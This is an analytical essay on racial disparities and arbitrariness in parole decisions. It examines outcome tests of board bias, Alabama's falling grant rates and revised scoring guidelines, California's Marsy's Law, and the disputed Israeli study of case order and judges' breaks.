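The obvious remedy is to compare people with the same offence, disciplinary record and risk score. But this comparison hides any discrimination by the people who wrote the records. Take an invented prison with 100 white and 100 Black prisoners, where 40 in each group break a rule. Guards write up all 40 of the Black rule-breakers but only 20 of the white ones. The parole board releases 60% of prisoners without a report and 10% of those with one, whatever their race:

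| | With a report | Without a report | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| White prisoners | 20 | 80 | 2 + 48 = 50 |
| Black prisoners | 40 | 60 | 4 + 36 = 40 |

Black prisoners behaved exactly as well as white prisoners, yet ten fewer of them are released. A researcher who controls for disciplinary reports will find no racial gap, because the board treats equal records equally. That finding is correct about the board but misleading about the effect of race on release. A quarter of the white prisoners with clean records had broken a rule, while none of the Black prisoners with clean records had. By trusting the records, the board unknowingly holds Black prisoners to a higher standard of actual conduct.

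New York's disciplinary records give some reason for this worry. The New York State Inspector General examined 385,057 misbehaviour reports from 2015 to 2020 and found that Black prisoners were 22% more likely than white prisoners to receive one, and Hispanic prisoners 12% more likely. In 2020 the figures rose to 38% and 29%. The disparities extended well beyond a few prisons or officers, and were often larger for offences that require less physical evidence, where officers have more discretion. But the Inspector General's statistical adviser concluded that the data could not separate bias from real differences in conduct.

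Such reports can strongly affect the outcome of a parole hearing. Houser, Vîlcică and colleagues (2019), in *Mental Health Risk Factors and Parole Decisions*, cite a study in which misconduct in prison cut the odds of release by 91%, which would lower a 70% chance of release to 17%. Pennsylvania's scoring form suggests refusing parole at seven points, and Anwar and Fang note that a record of serious misconduct adds five.

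If half of white prisoners in New York had a damaging disciplinary record, a 22% higher likelihood would mean 61% of Black prisoners had one. If such a record lowered the release rate by 50 percentage points, this difference would produce a gap of 5.5 points, a little under half of the state's recent gap. The 50% and the 50 points are guesses, but discipline would need a very large effect to explain the whole gap alone.

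According to WitnessLA, researchers who studied parole for people serving life sentences in California found that professional assessments differed by race and that commissioners relied on them. Bell's regression for California controlled for the psychologist's impression, so it would treat any bias in that impression as a legitimate difference between candidates.

The racial difference in time served depends on the choice of controls in Pennsylvania too. Anwar and Fang found that Black men served 0.6 months less than white men with the same sentence, age and broad type of offence, and Hispanic men three months less, which makes the board seem to favour minorities. But judges had given Black men minimum terms 0.8 months longer, and Hispanic men 2.0 months longer, than white men of the same age and offence type. When Anwar and Fang did not control for the judge's sentence, time served no longer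 differed by race. The board may have been offsetting harsher sentences, although judges could have had reasons for those sentences that the data did not record.

### Judging the board by what happens after release

The outcome test looks at how people behave after release, so researchers do not need to control for everything the board knew. Mechoulan and Sahuguet (2011), in *Assessing Racial Discrimination in Parole Release*, trace the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who suggested that if banks discriminate against minority borrowers, those who get loans should default less often than white borrowers. Similarly, a board that demands more of Black prisoners will release only the safest of them, and they should reoffend less than released white prisoners.

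Its main weakness is that discrimination affects borderline cases, while the data show the average. In a hypothetical example, a board assesses 100 prisoners in each of two groups. In group X, 60 have a 10% risk of reoffending, 20 have a 30% risk and 20 have a 50% risk. In group Y, 40 have a 20% risk, 40 have a 30% risk and 20 have a 50% risk.

| Highest risk the board accepts | X released | X reoffend | Y released | Y reoffend |
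|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for both groups | 80 | 12 (15%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| 30% for X, 20% for Y | 80 | 12 (15%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |

When the board applies the same risk limit to everyone, released members of Y reoffend more often, so a simple outcome test would suggest that the board favours them. The test gives the same result when the board refuses 40 members of Y whom it would have released had they belonged to X. In that case, the difference in treatment shows only among the riskiest people released from each group, whose risk is 30% in X and 20% in Y. Economists call this the inframarginality problem, because the average reoffending rate includes people well below the limit.

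Researchers have also applied outcome tests to police searches. According to *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, some found that searches of white and Black drivers were equally successful and inferred that the police were unbiased. That inference holds only if the average search is as likely to succeed as the borderline one. Two studies published in final form in 2015 argue that a similar condition holds for parole because a board chooses when to release someone as well as whether to.

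### Mechoulan and Sahuguet: violations in many states

Mechoulan and Sahuguet model a board that wants to avoid two mistakes. Keeping someone in prison who would have obeyed the parole conditions causes a loss C₁, and releasing someone who breaks them causes a loss C₂. If the chance of a violation is p, the expected loss is p × C₂ from release and (1 − p) × C₁ from refusal, so the board should release anyone whose p is below C₁ / (C₁ + C₂). If a violation is twice as bad as a needless refusal, the limit is one third. A board that considers a Black parolee's violation three times as bad as a needless refusal will set a limit of one quarter for Black prisoners.

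A prisoner whose risk of violating parole is above the board's limit can reach the limit by waiting, because a later release leaves less time on parole in which to violate it. If the board releases each person just as their risk falls to the limit, everyone it releases is a borderline case, and their average risk equals the limit. Then, among people of the same race with the same sentence, time served should not predict violations. Mechoulan and Sahuguet found roughly this pattern under board release, where an extra month in prison changed the probability of a violation by at most 0.1 percentage points.

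One study used national records of people who left parole between 1983 and 2003, but had to discard most states because of missing or implausible data. In the remaining states where boards alone decided release, 43% of Black parolees and 32% of white parolees violated parole. The gap was at least ten percentage points in every state with board release except Utah, and it persisted across sentence lengths and types of crime.

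Taken literally, the model implies that boards were stricter with white prisoners. Mechoulan and Sahuguet declined to call this deliberate discrimination. They suggested that boards might be equalising time served rather than risk, since Black and white prisoners spent about the same time in prison for a given sentence. Their 2015 published version, *Assessing Racial Disparities in Parole Release*, concludes more narrowly that the results are "not consistent with" bias against African Americans.

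Parole officers could have produced the gap instead, by sending Black parolees back to prison more readily. Mechoulan and Sahuguet argue against this explanation, noting that the gap was smaller among people released automatically by law, although the same officers supervised them. But people released automatically had served longer and so spent less time on parole, which would shrink the gap even if officers were equally biased against Black parolees in both groups.

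### Anwar and Fang: violent crime in Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania data record why each person returned to prison, which helps separate the parolee's conduct from the officer's discretion. About 43% of Black parolees and 35% of white parolees violated parole. Roughly five-sixths of that difference came from technical violations, such as failing to report to an officer. Hardly any came from violent or sexual crime, for which 1.4% of Black parolees and 1.3% of white parolees returned to prison. If other states were similar, much of the gap Mechoulan and Sahuguet found reflects rule-breaking that officers could punish or overlook.

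Anwar and Fang also modelled the board's decision month by month. In their model, B is the cost of holding a prisoner for a month, C is the harm from a new crime, and D is a prejudiced board's aversion to releasing someone from a group it dislikes. Each month of good behaviour makes the board more confident that the prisoner has reformed. The board releases him when his expected monthly rate of reoffending falls to (B − D) / C. Prejudice raises D and so lowers this threshold, which means that released members of the disliked group should reoffend at a lower rate than other released prisoners.

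The argument works only for people released between the minimum and maximum terms. Someone released on the first possible day may have been far below the limit, and someone held to the maximum may have been above it. Anwar and Fang could exclude both groups, but Mechoulan and Sahuguet's data did not identify people released at the minimum. In Pennsylvania, that group made up 29% of everyone paroled.

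That left about 6,200 men. Anwar and Fang estimated how fast the probability of a new violent or sexual crime rose with time on parole. The initial monthly rate was about 0.10% for white and Hispanic men and 0.14% for Black men, and the differences were not statistically significant. They found no evidence of racial prejudice.

However, the test could have missed a good deal of prejudice. Only about 120 men in the whole sample returned for violent or sexual crimes while on parole, so the standard error on the Black–white difference is large. The true rate for Black men could have been around 40% below the white rate, which in this model would mean substantial prejudice against them.

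The result also depends on which crimes the board cares about. When Anwar and Fang counted all new crimes or all returns to prison, Black men had the higher rate, which would imply prejudice against white men. They rejected those measures because only violent crime fitted the model's other predictions. But several of those predictions were that race and time served would have no effect, and effects on an outcome as rare as violent crime are hard to detect. Their stronger argument is practical. A violent crime by a parolee can bring political trouble for the board, as happened in 1995 when a Pennsylvania parolee killed a police officer and the governor demanded tighter procedures. A conviction for violent crime also automatically sends a parolee back to prison, which leaves less room for bias by parole officers.

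This test can miss discrimination. Suppose a board knows that one group has a higher average risk and makes its members wait longer than otherwise identical people from another group. If the board's risk estimates are accurate, both groups will reoffend at the same rate and the test will find no prejudice. Anwar and Fang call this statistical discrimination and treat it as efficient, but the board is still treating similar people differently because of their race. They estimate that the board required a 60% probability of reform from white prisoners, 82% from Black prisoners and 93% from Hispanic prisoners, which is consistent with such discrimination. However, the white figure is so imprecise that the differences could be due to chance.

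### Prejudice, inherited disadvantage or neither

Jason Williamson, the executive director of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, believes that commissioners' conscious and unconscious biases largely explain New York's gap. He told WAER that commissioners may give white applicants the benefit of the doubt more readily. The prison department replied that the board considers many factors required by law. That is true, but it does not explain the gap, because the department did not show how far those factors differ by race. The wide gap for minor property crimes is the best evidence for Williamson's view. However, the published rates since 2016 are not adjusted for other factors, so they cannot support his claim that there is "no rational explanation".

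People who stress inherited disadvantage can point to the disciplinary reports and to California's assessments. They also have a possible explanation for New York's growing parole gap. The state's prison population fell by 41% between 2015 and July 2022, and violent offenders became a larger share of it, so the people who now come before the board may differ from those of 2016. The disciplinary gap also jumped in 2020, shortly before the parole gap widened. That timing suggests a link, but the parole gap was narrowest in 2021, when some files should already have contained the new reports.

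The two outcome studies are the main evidence for the view that boards add no bias of their own. They are evidence against the idea that prejudice against Black prisoners is universal, but weak evidence about New York today, because Pennsylvania had no unadjusted racial gap in release rates and Mechoulan and Sahuguet's main analysis covered people who left prison by 1997.

Danziger and colleagues analyzed Israeli parole data covering 1,112 rulings by eight Jewish judges, about 30% of them on Arab prisoners. They found no significant effect of ethnicity and concluded that the judges treated prisoners equally. Their estimate implies that if a Jewish prisoner had a 36% chance of success, a comparable Arab prisoner would have about a 31% chance, with a margin of error from 25% to 38%. That range is consistent with equal treatment, but also with a considerable disadvantage for Arab prisoners.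 The analysis also controlled for previous imprisonment, which could conceal discrimination by police or courts.

Comparing strict and lenient panels is a better way to identify borderline cases. Suppose New York's panels receive their cases at random, and that of every 100 white applicants, strict panels release 40, of whom four reoffend, while lenient panels release 60, of whom ten reoffend. The 20 additional releases add six reoffenders, a rate of 30%. If the same calculation for Black applicants gave 20%, panels would be requiring a lower risk of reoffending from them in borderline cases, whatever the two groups' average reoffending rates were.

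This method requires lenient panels to release everyone strict panels would release, plus some others. Pattern noise breaks that condition, because a panel that is lenient overall may still be stricter about old murders or recent misconduct. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing panels within each type of case, but they would need records that link each panel's decisions to later convictions.

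## Case records: grant rates that shift with politics and rule changes

A prisoner's chances of parole can depend even more on the year of the hearing than on who sits on the panel. In New York, grant rates differed by 20 percentage points between a lenient commissioner's panels and a strict one's. In Alabama, the grant rate fell by 45 percentage points in five years.

### Alabama's board and its guidelines

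A three-member board decides parole in Alabama. The grant rates below and the last rate suggested by the board's own guidelines come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026). Corrections1 reported the suggested rates for 2023 and 2024. Fiscal years end in September.

| Fiscal year | Decisions | Grant rate | Rate the guidelines suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
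| 2018 | 6,993 | 53% | – |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 31% | – |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 20% | – |
| 2021 | 4,232 | 15% | – |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 10% | – |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 8% | about 80% |
| 2024 | 2,786 | 20% | 75–90% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 23% | – |
| 2026, to June | 2,214 | 21% | 13% |

The state's 2019 overhaul of the board cannot explain the first part of the fall. According to Alabama Smart Justice's *Grim Outlook For Parole-Eligible People In Alabama Prisons*, new leadership took over in September 2019, the last month of a fiscal year in which the grant rate had already dropped by 22 percentage points. Earlier, in July 2018, Jimmy O'Neal Spencer, whom the board had paroled, murdered three people in Guntersville. That autumn the governor halted early parole hearings and ordered the board to correct its procedures. The new leadership then lowered the grant rate further. Among people with the most serious offences,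 it fell by half from 22% in fiscal 2019.

A weaker pool of applicants might also explain the fall, and the board's guidelines offer a rough check. The guidelines, which the board adopted in 2020, awarded points for the severity of the offence, criminal history, conduct in prison and risk of reoffending, and a total of seven or lower suggested release. By this measure most applicants in 2023 were suitable for release, but the board refused more than nine in ten. Alabama Daily News puts the board's conformity with its guidelines on granting parole at 12% that year. In fiscal 2024 the grant rate more than doubled, although the guidelines had not changed and suggested release about as often as before.

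Legislators were angry that the Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles ignored its own scoring system, and they made part of its funding conditional on new guidelines. In response, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Bureau of Pardons and Paroles board proposes scoring guideline changes* (2025), the board proposed raising the maximum score for the severity of the offence from two points to four and counting any crime with a victim as at least "high" severity. Release would require five points or fewer, instead of seven or fewer. Scores from six to eight would be neutral, and nine or more would suggest denial. The board adopted revised guidelines that July. In *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (2025), it called the extra weight on severity "small" and noted that applicants would also get credit for education.

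The board's decisions now match its guidelines far more often because the guidelines have moved closer to the board's existing release rate. Under the old guidelines, if the scores suggested releasing 80 people in 100 and the board released eight, the two agreed in at most 28 cases. Those were the eight people released and the 20 whose scores were against release. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the bureau reported agreement in 87% of cases, though the board was releasing about the same share of applicants as in the previous two years. The guidelines now suggest release so rarely that the board releases more people than they suggest, probably by paroling some with neutral scores.

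Replacing the board's chair made little lasting difference either. In July 2025 the governor replaced Leigh Gwathney, under whom grant rates had been lowest, with Hal Nash. Alabama Political Reporter (2025) found that the board granted 32.4% of requests on the next two hearing days, up from 18.1% in June, though Nash did not attend. Two days are too few to establish a trend, and by December the monthly rate was 15%. It rose to 31% in May 2026, when the guidelines also suggested more releases than in any other month that year. By the end of August the board had granted parole in 560 of 2,752 hearings, or 20.3%, according to ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability* (2026), an unofficial dashboard that draws on state reports.

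Alabama enacted a law revising its parole criteria in April, according to BillTrack50's *AL HB86* (2026). Yellowhammer News' *Ivey names federal agent who chased Alabama's 'most hardened offenders' to Parole* (2026) reports the appointment of a new board member who spent 25 years at the federal agency for firearms and explosives. Applicants still cannot speak at their own hearings, though the board has agreed to accept recorded videos. In *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*, Holmes (2026) describes an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found that opposition at the hearing sharply reduced the chance of release, while a low risk score made little difference.

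### Other states since 2019

Alabama is an extreme case of a common trend. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, the Prison Policy Initiative's survey of 35 states, found that grant rates were lower in 2023 or 2024 than in 2019 in 21 states and higher in seven. These eight states, from the Prison Policy Initiative's figures, show how much the size and direction of the change varied:

| State | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
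|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| Louisiana | 56% | 48% | 20% |
| Georgia | 38% | 53% | 28% |
| Tennessee | 35% | 32% | 22% |
| Alabama | 31% | 15% | 20% |
| California | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Texas | 36% | 38% | 39% |
| South Dakota | 47% | 48% | 55% |

Comparing grant rates between states is risky because boards record their decisions differently. The Initiative tried to standardise the data, for example by counting a postponed decision as a denial, but could not remove every difference. Comparing a state's grant rates over time is safer, although the people who apply may change. The 25 states with usable totals held about 68,000 fewer hearings at the end of the period than at the start. If the applicants with the strongest cases were the ones missing, grant rates would have fallen without any board becoming stricter.

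That explanation does not fit South Carolina well. Its board held slightly more hearings in 2021 than in 2019 but made fewer than half as many grants. Louisiana's figure for 2024 is harder to interpret because it rests on only 337 hearings, in the year the state almost abolished discretionary parole. Grant rates in Texas and California stayed within four or five points throughout, so large swings are not inevitable.

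### A ballot measure in California

State totals cannot isolate the effect of a rule, because the board members, the prisoners and the politics change along with it. California came closer to a controlled test in 2008, when it changed its parole hearings but kept the same legal grounds for granting parole. On 4 November, 53.8% of voters approved Proposition 9, known as Marsy's Law. It gave victims and their families a larger part in hearings and changed how long a refused prisoner had to wait for the next one. Commissioners had previously set a wait of one to five years, with one as the default. From 15 December they had to choose 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 years, with 15 as the default.

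Dalke and McConnell (2024), in *The Reluctant Bureaucrat*, studied the change using transcripts of 11,704 hearings from 2007 to 2010. A prisoner heard on 12 December 2008 faced the same board as one heard on 16 December, but only the second came under the new law. Dalke and McConnell fitted one curve to outcomes before 15 December and another to outcomes after it, and took the gap between the curves at that date as the law's effect. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, allows for trends already under way that would bias a simple comparison of averages.

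The main analysis used 3,293 hearings within 295 days of the change. It included only hearings led by commissioners who had presided both before and after the law, so new appointments cannot account for the results. The design would fail if anyone had moved hearings to avoid the law, or if a different kind of prisoner had begun to appear on the same date. Dalke and McConnell found no sign of moved hearings and no statistically significant jump in prisoners' race, age, birthplace, offence or time served. But these checks are imprecise. The researchers estimate that prisoners heard just after the change had served almost a year longer than those heard just before, with a margin of error of more than a year.

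The law had no detectable effect on grants. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.7 percentage points from a base of 8.5%, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the law could have cut the grant rate by more than half or nearly doubled it. The effect on waiting times was much clearer. The average wait, counting a grant as zero, rose from 2.0 years before the law to 4.1 after it.

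Longer waits between hearings reduce a prisoner's chance of release even if the chance at each hearing stays the same. Someone with an 8.5% chance at each hearing and a hearing every two years has six hearings in 12 years, and a 41% chance of being granted parole in that time. With a hearing every four years, they have three hearings and a 23% chance. This loss does not appear in the grant rate, which covers only the hearings that take place.

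Commissioners applied the law less severely than it allowed. If they had kept choosing the same position on the list of options, so that a one-year wait became three years and a two-year wait became five, the average wait would have been 5.3 years. If they had chosen the new option closest to the wait they would have set before, it would have been about 3.3 years. The actual average was about two-fifths of the way from the lower figure to the higher. Two years later, commissioners told the researcher Kathryne Young, whose interviews Dalke and McConnell cite, that they supported the 15-year maximum but thought the loss of short waits was unfair to people nearly ready for release.

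Commissioners also deliberated about 17% longer, then gave their reasons in 14% fewer sentences, and mentioned Marsy's Law in nearly a quarter of decisions. Dalke and McConnell measured how close the wording of each decision was to vocabularies for five moral themes, such as care and loyalty. Both praising and condemning language about loyalty and sanctity became less prominent, while references to documents increased. In *The Language of Punishment*, a newer version of the study, they interpret this as reluctant compliance.

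The evidence that explanations became shorter is stronger than the evidence that they used less moral language. The shifts in vocabulary were small, Dalke and McConnell tested dozens of measures, and neither blaming language nor overall tone changed detectably. Whether or not giving reasons improves decisions, a prisoner who gets a shorter explanation has less guidance on what to work on before the next hearing, which is now years further away.

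### Does one parolee's crime affect other prisoners?

Alabama's grant rate fell soon after the Guntersville murders, which suggests that one parolee's crime can reduce unrelated prisoners' chances of release. Similar episodes have occurred elsewhere, such as the 1995 killing that led Pennsylvania's governor to demand tighter procedures. After a parolee murdered the head of Colorado's prison department, the parole agency became less tolerant of misconduct by people already on parole, and recorded recidivism rose. The Colorado case shows that such a crime can make officials stricter, but not that it affects release decisions.

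The evidence on release decisions is suggestive at best. Alabama's figures are annual, so they cannot show whether grants fell in the weeks after the murders or only after the governor intervened. The number of decisions also fell by more than a third in the following fiscal year, which may have changed the mix of applicants. People also remember crimes that were followed by a crackdown better than similar crimes that were not.

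A better test would borrow the California design. Researchers would compare prisoners the board heard in the weeks before a notorious crime with those it heard in the weeks after, using only hearings scheduled before the crime. They would need to repeat this for every crime that met a definition set in advance, including crimes that seemed to have no effect.

### Why blame favours denial

There is good theoretical reason to expect such an effect. Everyone can see the board's mistake when a released prisoner commits a serious crime, but not when the board holds someone who would have lived peacefully, because that person never gets the chance to prove it. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Parole 101* notes that governors appoint most board members and that fear of a backlash can shape their decisions.

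Mechoulan and Sahuguet's formula for the highest risk a board should accept shows how strong this influence could be. If a bad release does four times as much harm as a needless refusal, the limit is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose a commissioner gives full weight to the harm of a bad release, because of the blame it brings, but only a tenth of the weight to the harm of a needless refusal, which falls mostly on the prisoner. The limit drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 4), or about 2.4%. The commissioner could then refuse nearly everyone without being prejudiced or believing in harsher punishment.

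Parole boards are also blamed for denials, but usually for the total number rather than for individual cases. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported that legislators questioned Gwathney in October 2024 about the board's low release rates and about information they had requested months earlier. Alabama's prisons are badly overcrowded, which gives politicians a reason to care about release rates. By then the grant rate had already recovered from 8% to 20%, possibly because criticism had been building. Even so, newspapers can easily name someone the board should not have released, while a legislator who complains about an 8% grant rate cannot identify which denials were mistakes.

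Low grant rates alone do not prove that members fear blame. Some may sincerely favour longer punishment, and a governor who fears blame can appoint people who do. Comparing each member's votes soon after appointment with their votes near reappointment could separate these explanations. Members should become stricter as reappointment approaches if they fear losing their seats, but not if they simply favour longer punishment.

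### Is a change of policy arbitrary?

Elected governments are entitled to change penal policy, and two people who commit the same crime a year apart can properly receive different sentences if the law changed in between. A parole board that answers to elected officials can claim some of the same freedom. When Alabama's grant rate reached 10%, the state's attorney general defended it by saying that "the paramount duty of the board is to ensure public safety" (Alabama Public Radio, 2023). The governor chose Nash as chair, and the state senate confirmed him unanimously. On this view, a prisoner who was refused parole in 2023 but would have been released in 2018 faced a stricter policy, and has no more grounds for complaint than someone sentenced under a new statute.

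The objection holds for Marsy's Law, because commissioners could lawfully cite the new law as a reason, and often did. One can still argue that lengthening the waits of people already in prison was unfair, but that is a complaint about the content of the law.

It fails for Alabama between 2020 and 2025, because the board's decisions conflicted with its published policy. The board considered revising its guidelines in February 2024 and voted not to change them. The board could fairly reply that the guidelines were advisory and that members also had to weigh the file and the testimony. But discretion to depart from a guideline is meant for cases that the guideline fits badly. A board that rejects most recommendations for release is following a different, unwritten policy, which nobody can therefore challenge or rely on. A prisoner also could not have learned from the guidelines why the chance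 of release was 8% one year and 20% the next.

The 2025 revision removed much of this defect. The board published a draft of the new scores, took public comments, and has mostly followed the scores since. Critics can now argue over the policy question of whether the scores give too much weight to the original crime.

Public anger over a single crime is a weaker basis for change. The crime may expose a real fault in how a board checks its files, which it is then reasonable to correct, but it provides very little evidence about other prisoners' risk. Alabama's board made 3,730 grants in fiscal 2018, so one more released person committing murder would raise the estimated risk of murder for a typical grant by about 0.03 percentage points.

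## The Israeli hearings: does the order of cases change the outcome?

A parole board can defend a harder line after a notorious murder as policy, but it cannot defend a refusal that depends on a prisoner's place in the queue. The best-known evidence that the order of cases affects the outcome is Danziger and colleagues' study of Israeli parole boards. Daniel Kahneman edited the paper for the journal and described it the same year in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) counted more than 1,400 citations of the study by October 2021.

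Within months of publication, two other researchers objected that the order of the cases was not random. Their objection is still unresolved for the 2011 data, mainly because neither side published the figures needed to settle it.

### What the study found

The data cover 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22 years' experience on average and sat on two boards, which together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Danziger and colleagues left out about five cases a day in which the prosecution and defence had already agreed on the result, because the judge approved every such agreement.

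Each day had two food breaks, and the judge chose when to take them. The first, for a sandwich and fruit, began around ten o'clock and lasted 38 minutes on average. The second, for lunch, began between 12:46 and 2:10 and lasted 57 minutes. The breaks split the day into three *decision sessions*, or uninterrupted runs of cases. On average, the judge heard about eight cases in the first session and 11 in the second, which leaves three or four for the third.

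At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate was lower for cases with a later *ordinal position*, or place in the sequence since the last break. It fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the beginning of a session than at the end.

Prisoners with similar records also fared differently depending on when in a session their cases were heard. Danziger and colleagues took men who had a rehabilitation plan and no more than one previous imprisonment, and sorted them into eight groups by time served and whether they had been imprisoned before. Across the groups, the success rate ranged from 33% to 63% for men among the first three cases of a session, and from 9% to 27% for those among the last three. Some of these percentages come from fewer than 20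 cases.

The fall to nearly zero depends on a few long sessions. The first session of the day ranged from two to 28 cases, so only the longest sessions contributed to the latest positions. The published graph already omits the last 5% of the data from each session. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues note that if the graph covered only 80% of cases, the drop would be about 45 percentage points instead of 65, which is still a fall from roughly 65% to 20%.

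After any given number of cases, a judge was also more likely to stop for a break if they had granted a larger share of requests so far that day. Late positions in a session therefore came disproportionately from days when the judge was granting a smaller share. This alone would make the graph slope downwards, even if the success rate stayed flat within every session.

### How the regression works

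To check whether weaker cases simply came later, Danziger and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a favourable ruling when the other factors stay fixed. In simplified form, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = J + a × position + b × previous imprisonments + other factors

Here p is the probability of a favourable ruling. J is a separate constant for each judge, so differences in leniency between judges cannot produce the result. The other factors are the gravity of the crime, the months served, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme would accept the prisoner. This last control can have little effect on the estimates, because 98.3% of prisoners had a programme.

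In one version, a is −0.217 and b is −0.250. Each step down the queue therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.80, which lowers them almost as much as one more previous imprisonment does (0.78). If a prisoner at the head of the queue has a 65% chance (odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86), the same prisoner ten places later has odds of 1.86 × e^(−2.17), or 0.21, which is a chance of about 17%.

The main analysis instead compared each of the first three cases in each of the day's three sessions with the cases that followed, while allowing for a steady decline over the day. Six of these nine early positions had a statistically significant advantage, and the first case after lunch had by far the largest. The second case after the morning break and the third case after lunch did not clearly benefit. The results hardly changed when Danziger and colleagues kept only the parole requests or left out each judge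 in turn.

They also considered whether judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings in mind. If so, a judge who had already granted many requests should have become less likely to grant the next one, but the opposite happened. This is good evidence against a quota, though clusters of strong cases could produce the same pattern.

Some versions of the regression control for the share of requests granted so far that day, which should remove part of the distortion from long sessions. A case's position in the order still mattered in those versions.

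The recorded traits were spread fairly evenly through the queue. Danziger and colleagues counted four of 20 correlations between order and prisoners' records as significant, none of them stronger than about 0.08. People with more previous imprisonments came slightly later in the day, but not significantly later within a session. People with more serious crimes came slightly earlier, which should have weakened the pattern if the seriousness of the crime had any effect. But the original analysis did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer or how the prisoner had behaved in prison, and both could matter a great deal.

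Hardly anyone involved seems to have noticed an effect. Of 16 board members who answered a survey, 15 thought that order made no difference, and one thought that the chances of parole improved during a session. When 23 defence lawyers listed what influences parole decisions, none mentioned order. Lawyers also waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings, and left by a different door, so they are unlikely to have competed for the places after a break. The boards' own routines could still have put the cases in a non-random order.

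### Hunger, fatigue or neither

Danziger and colleagues interpreted their results through *depletion*, the hypothesis that making decisions uses up a mental resource and pushes people towards the easier choice. They inferred that refusal was easier because unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable ones. The written decisions were also shorter for unfavourable rulings, at 47 words compared with 90.

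But they did not measure hunger or fatigue. They acknowledged that they had not directly measured the judges' mental resources or mood, and that they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest because every break included a meal. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, fairly says they "cautiously" speculated about depletion.

One result counts against hunger as an explanation. Judges should get hungrier as time passes, regardless of how many cases they have heard. Danziger and colleagues found that the minutes elapsed in a session predicted rulings when they left the number of cases out of the analysis. When they included both, only the number of cases had an effect. They took this as a hint that making decisions wears judges down more than the passage of time does, though they warned that the two measures rise together, with a correlation of 0.72.

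However, their result does not favour depletion over every other explanation. A case's position would also predict the ruling better than the clock if a board's routine put weaker cases at the end of the queue.

Prison Legal News gave the public a simpler account in *Israeli Study Shows Parole Decisions May be Affected by Whether Board Members are Hungry*, which reported that the odds of parole fell as the time since the members' last meal increased. The study encouraged this reading by opening with the old joke that justice is "what the judge ate for breakfast" and ending by suggesting that the joke might fit human decision-making in general.

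### The objection that the order was not random

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in a letter published in the same journal in October 2011, titled *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They examined the original data, collected 227 further decisions, and interviewed lawyers, a judge and officials about how the hearings worked. They concluded that three practices affected the order of cases.

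The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another afterwards. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last within each session. They made up about a third of all cases in the new data and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Lawyers with several clients also chose which to present first, and Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected that they began with their strongest cases.

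Hearing unrepresented prisoners last produces the pattern only if the board also takes its breaks between prisons. If the board heard all unrepresented prisoners at the end of the day, the success rate would fall only once, however many breaks the judge took. But if each break marks the change to a new prison, represented prisoners come first again just after the judge has eaten.

The original account of the procedure allows for this, because an order based on when lawyers arrive cannot determine when the board hears a prisoner who has no lawyer.

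### A decline without a tired judge

A hypothetical judge who never tires grants 35% of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 15% from those without, the same rates as in Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data. The judge sits for three sessions of six, nine and 12 cases, and each session covers a different prison. In every session, the last third of the prisoners have no lawyer.

| Position in session | Six cases | Nine cases | Twelve cases | Average success rate |
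|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 5–6 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 28% |
| 7–8 | – | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| 9 | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10–12 | – | – | 15% | 15% |

In each session, the parole rate drops abruptly once, when the unrepresented prisoners' cases begin. Because this happens at a different point in each session, the average across sessions declines gradually, just as it might if the judge were tiring. The rate returns to 35% after every break.

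If prisoners with and without lawyers had similar records, controlling for the seriousness of the crime or previous imprisonment would not remove this decline. Controlling for representation would remove it completely, because the success rate within each group never changes.

In this example, hearing unrepresented prisoners last can produce a decline of at most 20 percentage points, the gap between the two groups. Danziger and colleagues found a drop of about 45 points even when they left out the latest positions. This ordering could therefore explain a substantial part of their result, but not all of it unless the gap was much wider in their data than in the 227 new decisions.

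Lawyers who put their strongest clients first could make the decline steeper. Suppose half of the represented prisoners have a 55% chance of parole and half have a 15% chance. If all the stronger ones went first, the success rate would fall from 55% to 15%. But lawyers could sort only their own clients, so this would require most represented prisoners to share a lawyer with several others on the same day.

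### Whether a deferral is a rejection

The size of the drop also depends on whether deferrals count as rejections. Deferrals made up nearly half of what Danziger and colleagues counted as rejections. When Weinshall-Margel and Shapard left them out, they found that the success rate fell from about 75% to 42%, instead of to nearly zero.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 65 of every 100 early requests succeed, and that these are 75% of the requests the board decides. The board then refuses about 22 and defers 13. If 20 of every 100 late requests succeed, and these are 42% of the decided ones, it refuses about 28 and defers 52. From early to late requests, refusals rise by about 6 and deferrals by about 39. The published percentages may not cover exactly the same cases, but the calculation suggests that much of the decline in successful requests could come from deferrals rather than refusals.

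Combining refusals and deferrals is a reasonable way to test for depletion, which should push a judge towards leaving things as they are. But the two outcomes differ greatly for the prisoner, since a deferred case came back after about a month on average, whereas a refused prisoner often gets no second hearing. The combined figure therefore exaggerates how many people lost their chance of parole because their cases were heard late in a session.

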